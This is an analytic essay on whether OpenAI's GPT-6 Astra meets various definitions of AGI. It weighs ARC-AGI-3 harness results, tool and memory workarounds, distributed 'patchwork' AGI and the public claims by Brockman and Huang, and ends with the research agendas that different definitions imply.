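The foundation later built both features into a second official harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting.

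| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, although Astra oddly did worse there on low effort than on none. One likely explanation for the difference is that extra reasoning helps the model recover what it lost after the previous move. The adapter didn't raise the score by using more computing power, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

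The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because Astra's improvement over Sol comes partly from the model. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help, and that was on the easier public games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on those games but 7.8% on the unpublished ones used for Astra. The fairest measure of the model's contribution is the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the official harness, because comparing 7.8% with 99.9% changes both the model and the harness.

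ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But its human testers could remember what they had been thinking on the previous move, and a test that wiped their thoughts after every move would be a poor measure of how well people learn. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing models with people. The standard score also depends on how well a model decides what to write down for itself, a useful but narrower skill.

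### Which model leads

Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores of three of these models from the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

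ARC Prize's *Results* table lists Fable's score as 97.7% without naming the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% almost certainly involved an adapter.

Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are all so close to 100% that they barely separate the models, while the standard scores span more than 30 points. That is a good reason to keep publishing the standard scores, even if they are a poor way to compare models with people.

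Giving every model the same harness can also be unfair. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a model that is good at taking notes. When OpenAI first complained, the foundation replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. Since testing Astra, the foundation has decided to publish both kinds of score.

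### Harnesses that add tools

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, the harness that took Sol to 95.4%, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Besides preserving reasoning, Schema has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Their best score, 99%, combined the results of two Anthropic models. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the better result counted.

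ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

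That is sensible for comparisons with people. But Astra wrote the programs itself, for a game that nobody had explained to it, while people had built knowledge of a particular game into the harness that helped Opus 4.6. Although both models had help, only Astra's result is good evidence that a system can deal with something new. Judging a system with tools therefore requires knowing who supplied the knowledge of the task.

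### Workarounds for missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of some of this help. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, which can make the model seem more general than it is. Their main example involves long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Developers work around this gap by giving the model a very long context (the text it can read at one time). A coding assistant might reread an entire codebase for every request because it can't remember the code from the day before.

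They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work for tasks that build up experience over weeks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI office assistant reads 20,000 words a day and its context holds 700,000. After 35 working days the context is full, and the harness has to delete or summarise something to fit new material. A human assistant also forgets most of last month, but usually remembers important facts, such as the director's shellfish allergy.

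Search is another workaround, and it reduces how often a model makes up facts. But Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two separate weaknesses: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. A search tool can cover old conversations as well as the web, but it helps only if the model starts a relevant search. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant will miss a note about a shellfish allergy in an earlier conversation unless it checks for allergies.

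Such workarounds can still be very effective. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. The agents tested guesses about each game's rules and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. This entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever the agents learned about those games was in their context or files.

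Whether the system learned the games therefore depends on whether the files count as part of it. The model's weights contained no more knowledge of the games at the end than at the start, but the model and its files together had acquired the rules. This matters more than a few points on a benchmark for definitions that require learning, such as Chollet's or the one Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007, because someone who counts only the model could say it has learned nothing since its training ended, even if the model and its files can learn a game in an afternoon.

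### The calculator and the brain

Burnell and colleagues argue for judging the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest, and sometimes the parts may not be separable at all. Frieder's experience fits this, since the entry's performance came from many design choices working together. Burnell and colleagues add that testing the model alone would not show how the product behaves when people use it.

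They also point out that the brain, too, has modules with different but connected functions. Nobody says that a person can't really remember things just because one part of the brain stores memories and another produces speech, so having separate parts shouldn't count against a machine either.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to modules as such, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't. They suggest that a proper long-term memory might itself be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience. They object that long contexts and search do the job badly, which can be tested. If a system with files could remember a colleague's preferences for a year as well as a person could, calling its memory a contortion would criticize only its engineering. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give it full credit, because they measure how well a system keeps track of information,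 whatever the mechanism.

People use tools too, and they rarely consider an accountant less capable for using a spreadsheet. But Burnell and colleagues concede that counting tools has an awkward consequence. If intelligence belongs to the whole system, improving a model's harness makes the same model more intelligent. That is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Most people would say the calculator lets the person do more arithmetic without making them more intelligent.

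The problem is worst for tests that target one ability. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving the human participants the same tools. This works for search, because most adults can use a search engine. It works less well for a code interpreter, because few adults could use one to write a maze solver in the middle of a game, so the comparison might show mainly that the model can program.

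The two approaches suit different definitions. OpenAI's charter is about outperforming people at work, and people work with tools, so it makes little sense to test the AI without them. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is about mental abilities, so a tool that replaces one of those abilities undermines the test. In either case, a system should get credit only for tools it has wherever people use it, because a harness, unlike a brain's modules, can be swapped in a few minutes.

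### A set of specialised services

The system can also include more than one model and its tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with general abilities. Companies could instead develop a growing number of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would do AI research.

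In Drexler's view, that last kind of service makes the collection general. A fixed set of services, however large, would fail on any task its developers had not expected. A set that includes services that develop new ones can respond to an unexpected task by building something to do it. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", and the report's subtitle presents it as a form of general intelligence.

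*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes the related suggestion that general ability might first appear in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not AGI individually. AI agents can already communicate with one another and use tools. Tomašev and colleagues call such a group "patchwork AGI" and, to make it safer, propose agent marketplaces with rules, audits and records of each agent's reputation. If they are right, testing every agent separately could miss the point at which the group becomes an AGI.

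### One request, five tools

An invented example helps show where the generality might be. A bakery owner in Leeds receives a letter in German offering a new oven. She photographs the letter and asks, "Should I accept?"

1. A text reader turns the photograph into German text.
2. A translator puts the text into English. The oven costs £12,000 and uses less electricity than the old one.
3. A search tool finds the bakery's electricity price and what similar ovens cost.
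4. A calculator works out that the oven would save £250 a month and pay for itself in 48 months.
5. A writing tool explains this to the owner and drafts a polite reply asking for a discount.

No single tool on the list could have answered her, since the translator can't calculate and the calculator can't read. Together, the five tools gave useful business advice, but whether that makes the combination general depends on how their order was determined.

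Suppose a programmer wrote the sequence of steps in advance for offers from suppliers. If the owner then sends a letter from her daughter's school about a trip to Berlin, the tools will still calculate how many months the trip takes to pay for itself, though that calculation makes no sense for a school trip. Only the programmer understood what a supplier's offer requires, so the tools are no more general than a production line.

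If a language model read each request and chose the tools, it would send the school's letter to the translator and perhaps a calendar, but not to the calculator. This arrangement is far more general, and calling it a set of specialised tools is misleading because the language model can interpret a wide range of requests. But the model still couldn't do the job alone if it couldn't read photographs or do arithmetic reliably. The system's breadth depends on both the model's ability to work out what a request needs and the tools' ability to do it.

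The strongest case for a distributed AGI is a set of tools with no coordinator. Each tool does its part and posts what remains, and another tool picks it up. If this worked for almost any request, the set would be general even though no single tool tracked the whole task. This is possible in principle, since no single region of the brain is generally intelligent either. A company is a weaker precedent because each employee is already generally intelligent.

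Testing the tools one by one would not show how well they work together. If each of the five steps goes right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Tools that check one another's work could do better, so the only way to find out is to test the set on complete requests.

The word "set" also needs a limit, or all the AI programs in the world would count as one system. A reasonable minimum is that the set turns a request into a result without a person deciding what happens in between. If the bakery owner had to copy the translation into the calculator herself and decide what to add up, part of the generality would come from her. OpenAI's charter sets a similar limit by requiring autonomy. The 2007 definition would be harder for a loose market of tools to meet, since it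 also requires self-understanding and self-control, and it isn't obvious what in such a market would have them.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, days after Brockman and Huang made their claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, though it would be natural to count the result in Astra's favour. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step.

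Formalising a long proof takes mathematical skill, and Astra deserves credit for it. But finding the proof was a different achievement, and formalising it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it. Similarly, translating a great novel well takes an excellent writer, but we wouldn't conclude from the translation that the translator could have written the novel.

One could treat the two models as a single system, like the bakery's tools, and credit that system with both achievements. The claim would then be about the pair, which Astra's customers couldn't use because OpenAI had not released the other model.

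Pooling results from different models can also hide weaknesses. Suppose one model scores 95 in research mathematics and 30 at running an office, while another scores 40 and 90. Taking the better score in each area gives 95 and 90, which looks like one system that excels at both. The two models together could earn those scores on separate tasks if something reliably sent each task to the right model. They might still fail at a job that needs both abilities at once, such as running a mathematics research group, where choosing whom to hire depends on understanding the candidates' proofs.

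## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions

Brockman and Huang made their claims about a single model, GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence has to come from Astra and not from OpenAI's models taken together. Astra clearly meets the loosest definitions of AGI and clearly fails the strictest. Nobody has run the tests needed to judge it by most of the definitions in between.

### Claims from OpenAI and Nvidia

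At a press briefing on September 3, 2026, the day of the release, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't call the model AGI.

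Huang was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where the company built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had a reason to make the claim whether or not it was true. He had also said on a podcast in March that he thought AGI had already been achieved, as 吴 notes, which would mean that Astra wasn't the model that achieved it.

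Other OpenAI executives gave different answers. In late August the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") objects that nobody outside the company can check what the 80% is a percentage of. It also reports that Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, though according to 吴 he only came close to saying so.

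Astra's most striking score at launch came on a benchmark from ARC Prize, which wrote of the model, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance, but the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence yet to call Astra AGI.

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, so reporters supplied their own. The Next Web wrote that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it described as systems "generally smarter than humans". The charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, described a definition that covers all such work instead of most. Brockman's words don't fit any of these definitions very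 well, because he left the audience to decide whether Astra qualified, and someone applying a fixed definition wouldn't do that.

He came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the important thing was whether a system could learn, including from its user, and adapt to that person's needs. Whether the memory was in the model's weights or in written notes was, to him, a detail. But he also said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor, so even he wasn't claiming that Astra had passed this test.

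### The published scores

On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a long-standing conference on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that no test is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Others are poorly suited to a model without a body. The coffee test, for example, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

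The scores it quotes come mostly from OpenAI's launch tables. The table below adds results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and for the best Claude model OpenAI listed.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Sol | Best Claude model | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using ordinary computer software | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
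| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical work at a command line | 37.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | very hard academic questions | not given | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 18.1% | 31.4% | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra does very well when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but often fails at long processes with vague goals. The mathematics and office scores fit this pattern, but the Humanity's Last Exam score doesn't, because Astra missed more than 40% of the questions even though they have definite answers.

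It is hard to judge from these percentages whether Astra is AGI, because the launch tables include no human scores. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 73% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, by 65.7 to 61.2. If Astra's overall ability made it AGI, the case for calling Fable 5.1 AGI was at least as strong.

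### The verdicts

| Definition | Requirement | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reading | handles a very wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for | mathematics, legal documents, circuit boards, unfamiliar games | Met |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | at least equals an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks | language models had already reached this level in 2023 | Met |
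| Levels of AGI: Competent | at least equals the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | high scores in some fields, but no broad comparison with skilled adults | Untested |
| Skill acquisition | learns any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | fewer actions than the human baseline in most levels of ARC-AGI-3 | Untested beyond small games |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | full marks on every ability | no published profile | Untested |
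| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | no pass mark; one possible standard is beating the median adult in all ten | no published profile | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | highly autonomous, and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | mixed scores on professional tasks, no direct test | Untested, probably not met |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | completes at least eight of ten | good evidence for one or two | Untested, probably not met |
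| Superhuman reading | matches or beats top experts at nearly everything | clear gaps in academic questions and office work | Not met |

### Where the definitions disagree

The verdicts in the first and last rows differ only because the definitions differ. One person might call Astra AGI because of its breadth, while another might deny that it is AGI because experts can still beat it. Both might accept every score in the tables, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement.

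Agüera y Arcas takes the general-purpose view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it requires a great deal of knowledge about the world and leads to a much broader range of abilities. That isn't true of people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still play chess or compose music. But he argues that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models, and that the models can call on other software where they are weak.

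On this view Astra is AGI, but so were its predecessors, so Brockman's "AGI era" began years before he announced it. Astra is a better example than they were. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access, used it to build a website where visitors can walk around the Library of Alexandria, read its scrolls and compare historians' theories of its destruction. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") points out that the project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which are usually separate jobs.

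Astra does not meet the superhuman definition. Because that definition covers nearly everything, a few clear shortfalls are enough to rule a system out, and Astra has some on Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote the questions and knew the answers, but Astra got only 57.2% right, even with tools. Some of the official answers may be wrong, but Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, so errors in the answer key can't explain all of Astra's shortfall.

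Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, also applies a strict standard. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident it would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count against Astra under a definition that requires all human cognitive abilities, but would matter much less under one that requires only most of them, as Google DeepMind's grid does.

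Goertzel's standard is harder to identify. He told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly. Taken literally, this is hardly an objection to calling Astra human-level, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be AGI by most definitions. His complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is more substantial, but the definition he and Pennachin published in 2007 doesn't mention creativity.

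There is also some evidence against him. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. It is unclear how much of the work Astra did, but few people could have obtained that result on their own.

### Learning games and learning in general

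Astra's result in the skill-acquisition row surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people even when it eventually solved a game. With the adapter that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves.

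Astra has matched people at learning these games, at least when it can keep its reasoning from one move to the next. But the foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn. Nobody has measured how much practice Astra would need to learn to negotiate a lease or manage a difficult colleague, and success in a small puzzle with definite rules is weak evidence about either.

Bach's objection concerns how much a system has learned before it plays the games. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out this earlier learning, which Chollet's original formula includes, so on this point Bach is closer to Chollet than the benchmark is.

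But Bach's standard is above human level. A person who learned no better than other people would fail it, so it is a poor test of whether AI has matched human intelligence. It describes a better way of building a mind, and Astra could match humans in everything it does and still fall well short of it.

### Abilities and paid work without a direct test

Four rows concern performance across a wide range of abilities or jobs, and most of the evidence needed to judge Astra on them is missing. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the claim in its title. Astra may qualify as Competent on Google DeepMind's grid, but showing this would require testing Astra and people with the relevant skills on a broad set of tasks.

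The ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues would be easier to run because its tasks are public, but nobody seems to have published Astra's scores. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and Astra's score on that ability could depend on what counts as memory. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier parts of a session. Brockman would presumably count this as memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call it a workaround. The test requires full marks, so this decision could determine whether a system qualifies as AGI.

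Google DeepMind's framework also includes metacognition, which covers knowing when one is missing information. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter, as a sensible web designer would. But OpenAI chose the example, and one good question doesn't show how Astra compares with a representative sample of adults. Huxiu adds that almost all the favourable examples came from OpenAI or from people with early access or business ties to the company.

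OpenAI could do the most to show whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. Even a very high score wouldn't prove that Astra meets the definition, because GDPval consists of separate tasks that people can do at a desk, while the charter covers physical work and requires a high degree of autonomy.

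The evidence on autonomy is not encouraging. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Even at 80%, one job in five goes wrong, and someone has to check the work to find the failures. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose "serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. She seems to be right about the charter, at least. A system like Astra might one day meet the charter's standard, but OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra does.

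### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports, and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He then pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage regarded success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

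| Task, in brief | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | none |
| Understand a new novel's characters and their motives | scores of 96–100% at finding items in very long texts, which takes less understanding |
| Write short biographies without making things up | no direct test |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | excellent results on ARC-AGI-3, but only in small turn-based games |
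| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | praise from a legal software company, but no count of invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | scores of 50–75% on several coding benchmarks suggest it isn't reliable enough |
| Write a Pulitzer-level book | none |
| Write an Oscar-level screenplay | none |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | helped with the result on prime numbers; another model found the Navier–Stokes proof |
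| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | formalised the Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra has come closest to completing the last task, but that task requires success with any proof, and one long proof doesn't show that. The video-game task is probably the next closest. Most of the others remain open because nobody has tried them under agreed conditions. Some would be easy to test. For example, a few people could show Astra a film on its release day and ask what happened in it.

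Three of Marcus's ten tasks require work that could win a major prize. A system needs to complete eight to pass, so it must do at least one of those three, and almost every human would fail. The list is a reasonable bet about how far AI will get but a strange definition of general intelligence. It is closer to the superhuman reading than to any ordinary idea of human level.

Forrester makes a similar complaint and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also co-wrote the well-educated-adult definition, which has no such requirement. The dates don't support the accusation, since Marcus and Brundage made their bet around the start of 2025, months before that definition appeared and well over a year before Astra. It would be fairer to say that Marcus has endorsed two standards, and that a system could meet the definition he helped write while failing the test he cited against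 Huang.

### Models released since Astra

No model released by early December 2026 changes a verdict in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both beat the original Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which strengthens the case that leading models can learn unfamiliar games. These results have little bearing on the skill-acquisition row, where the doubt was about learning tasks other than games.

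OpenAI's unreleased models might do better on the Marcus–Brundage list, since judges could well accept the Navier–Stokes proof as a Nobel-level discovery. Only the model that found the proof would get credit for it, and that model would still need to complete seven more tasks. Filling in the untested rows depends more on new measurements than on new models. OpenAI could publish a GDPval score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and independent graders could give that model the ten-ability test, starting with whether it remembers the next day what someone told it.

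## How the definition decides what has to be built

A definition of AGI determines what a system still lacks, which suggests what to build next. An engineer who judged Astra by the ten-ability definition would probably spend the next year on memory, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new experiences. A colleague who accepted the superhuman reading could agree with every score, but would look at Astra's wrong answers to hard academic questions and work on science instead. The definition also determines what counts as progress. A breakthrough in research mathematics would be a big step towards superhuman AI, but it would add nothing to the ten-ability score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

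### From a definition to a research programme

Pei Wang, who helped organise the first full AGI conference in Memphis, presented a version of this argument there in 2008. He asked what researchers mean by "AI" and described five typical answers. Each calls for a machine that resembles the human mind in a different respect:

- its structure, which leads researchers to model the brain;
- its behaviour, which leads them to imitate human conversation, as in the Turing test;
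- its capability, which leads to programs that solve hard practical problems, such as Deep Blue;
- its functions, which leads to separate methods for reasoning, learning, vision and so on;
- its principles, which leads to a theory of how any mind should reason with what it has.

Wang considered all five legitimate but argued that they take research in very different directions. Success at one may contribute little to another. Deep Blue, for example, was a major success in capability but added little to our understanding of the brain.

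Wang (2019) argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a good definition should lead to fruitful research, as well as being simple, sharply bounded and close to common usage. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Anyone who accepts this will want to build systems that cope with shortages of both, and won't count training a model on more text with more chips as progress in itself. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. It points out that this would bring the definition closer to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. This small change would favour the work of a different group of researchers.

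A definition that mentions only performance does less to determine what has to be built. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* objects that such definitions give no guidance about what to build, and proposes one that lists parts of a mind instead. These parts include senses that feed a shared picture of the world, built-in drives, and a component that coordinates the rest.

The objection is partly right, because a definition such as "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" can show that a system falls short but not how to improve it. But a definition that lists the parts a system must have creates a worse problem, since it would exclude a system that could do everything a person can without those parts. The research programmes below are therefore the ones each definition naturally suggests, and in most cases another method could work better.

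### Wider coverage and lasting memory

Little remains to be built on the general-purpose reading. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the models of 2023 were already general, so the remaining work is to extend them to more languages and more kinds of image and sound, and to connect them to more tools. Engineers can track progress by counting the kinds of request a system handles sensibly. Making answers more reliable is still worthwhile, but on this reading it improves an AGI that already exists, much as later engineers improved on ENIAC.

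The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues leads to a narrower agenda. It requires full marks for every ability, so the only useful work is on abilities where a system loses points. GPT-5 lost the most on memory storage, where it did no better than GPT-4. A bigger model doesn't obviously help, because developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, and nothing a user says afterward can change them.

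Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights after release, which researchers call continual learning. But neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an accountant uses a model, and its developers train it every night on the day's conversations. After a month it might answer questions about the clients well but have become worse at French. Mixing old material into the nightly training reduces the damage but uses more computing power. A company with millions of users would also need separate weights for each customer, or a separate small add-on to the shared weights, to keep one firm's secrets out of another firm's answers.

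An engineer could instead leave the weights alone and improve the notes and search tools in the harness. That is cheaper and already works for short games, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not give it credit. An engineer who wants to meet their definition has to decide what counts as memory before choosing between the two approaches.

### Learning from a few examples

Chollet's measure gives little credit for skill that comes from heavy practice, so his definition directs effort towards getting more out of less.

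One natural method, which Chollet favours, is program synthesis, where a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. For example, a puzzle might show three coloured grids before and after an unknown change. The system has a stock of simple operations, such as "mirror" or "recolour the largest shape", and tries combinations until one turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. But with 20 operations and programs six steps long, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. If a neural network, supplying something like intuition, can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, the search has only 3⁶, or 729, programs to check.

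Astra complicates the case for this programme. OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model, yet with its reasoning preserved it learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the human baseline. In his definition, Chollet identified a real weakness in the models of 2019, but OpenAI has fixed much of it by other methods, at least in small games.

### The argument for world models

Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues also define their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, by speed of learning, and they use that definition to argue for a particular kind of system.

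Goldfeder and colleagues start from the point that a system can adapt quickly only if it already has general knowledge of the world. People can't label enough examples to supply that knowledge, so the system has to use self-supervised learning, in which it hides part of its data and tries to predict the missing part. The researchers acknowledge that language models also learn this way, by predicting the next word, so this step in the argument supports language models as much as their rivals.

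Goldfeder and colleagues think that predicting raw data is the wrong approach for the physical world, which has too much random detail. A system watching a windy street would waste most of its computation on the exact position of every leaf, when what matters is that a lorry is reversing. In their view, it should instead learn a compact description of the scene and predict how that changes. The system can then use this world model to simulate actions before taking any. A robot could predict, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth would make a glass fall.

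They also argue that language models are unsuited to long tasks because mistakes build up. According to LeCun, a model with a chance *e* of going wrong at each step has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* steps right. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

The formula is correct if every mistake ruins the job and the error rate never changes, but agents can notice a failed step and try again. From Astra's reported 80% success rate on 70-minute jobs, the formula predicts a 50% success rate at about 3.6 hours, but Huxiu's figure for 50% was 12 hours. Astra's reported success rate therefore falls more slowly than the formula predicts as jobs get longer. Astra may be correcting some of its mistakes, or its failures may come mostly from jobs it couldn't do at any length.

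The case for planning with a world model is stronger. Schema, the harness that did so well on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, plans with a program of rules, which is a world model. But a language model wrote that program, and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a different design. Their design may still be necessary for robots, because nobody could write down the rules of a kitchen the way one can for a grid game. They accept that their definition doesn't dictate an architecture, and they oppose having a single dominant one.

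### Agents for whole jobs

OpenAI's charter sets a target of highly autonomous systems that do most valuable work, so developers have to build systems that can do a whole job rather than only carry out tasks on request. An accounts assistant, for example, has to notice that an invoice is missing, chase the supplier, wait a week and remember why the invoice mattered. To build an agent that can do this, developers train models in simulated offices with email, spreadsheets and deadlines, and reward them for completing the whole job correctly. Reliability matters more for this target than brilliance, so a model that solves harder equations but still loses track of the invoice is no closer to meeting it.

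*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a measure that suits this route, the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An agent passes if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without learning that it is an AI. When agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived. The test's advantage is that employers set the standard, and they have reason to be careful. But it excludes work done in person, because the employer would see at once that the agent has no body.

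Taken literally, the charter's wording also requires robots for physical work. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives a reason to think robots need a separate research programme. Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everyone shares, and a system that only watches video never learns what its own actions would do. In the survey that accompanied the report, 75% of those who answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But only 31% of respondents chose to answer those questions, probably the ones most interested in the subject.

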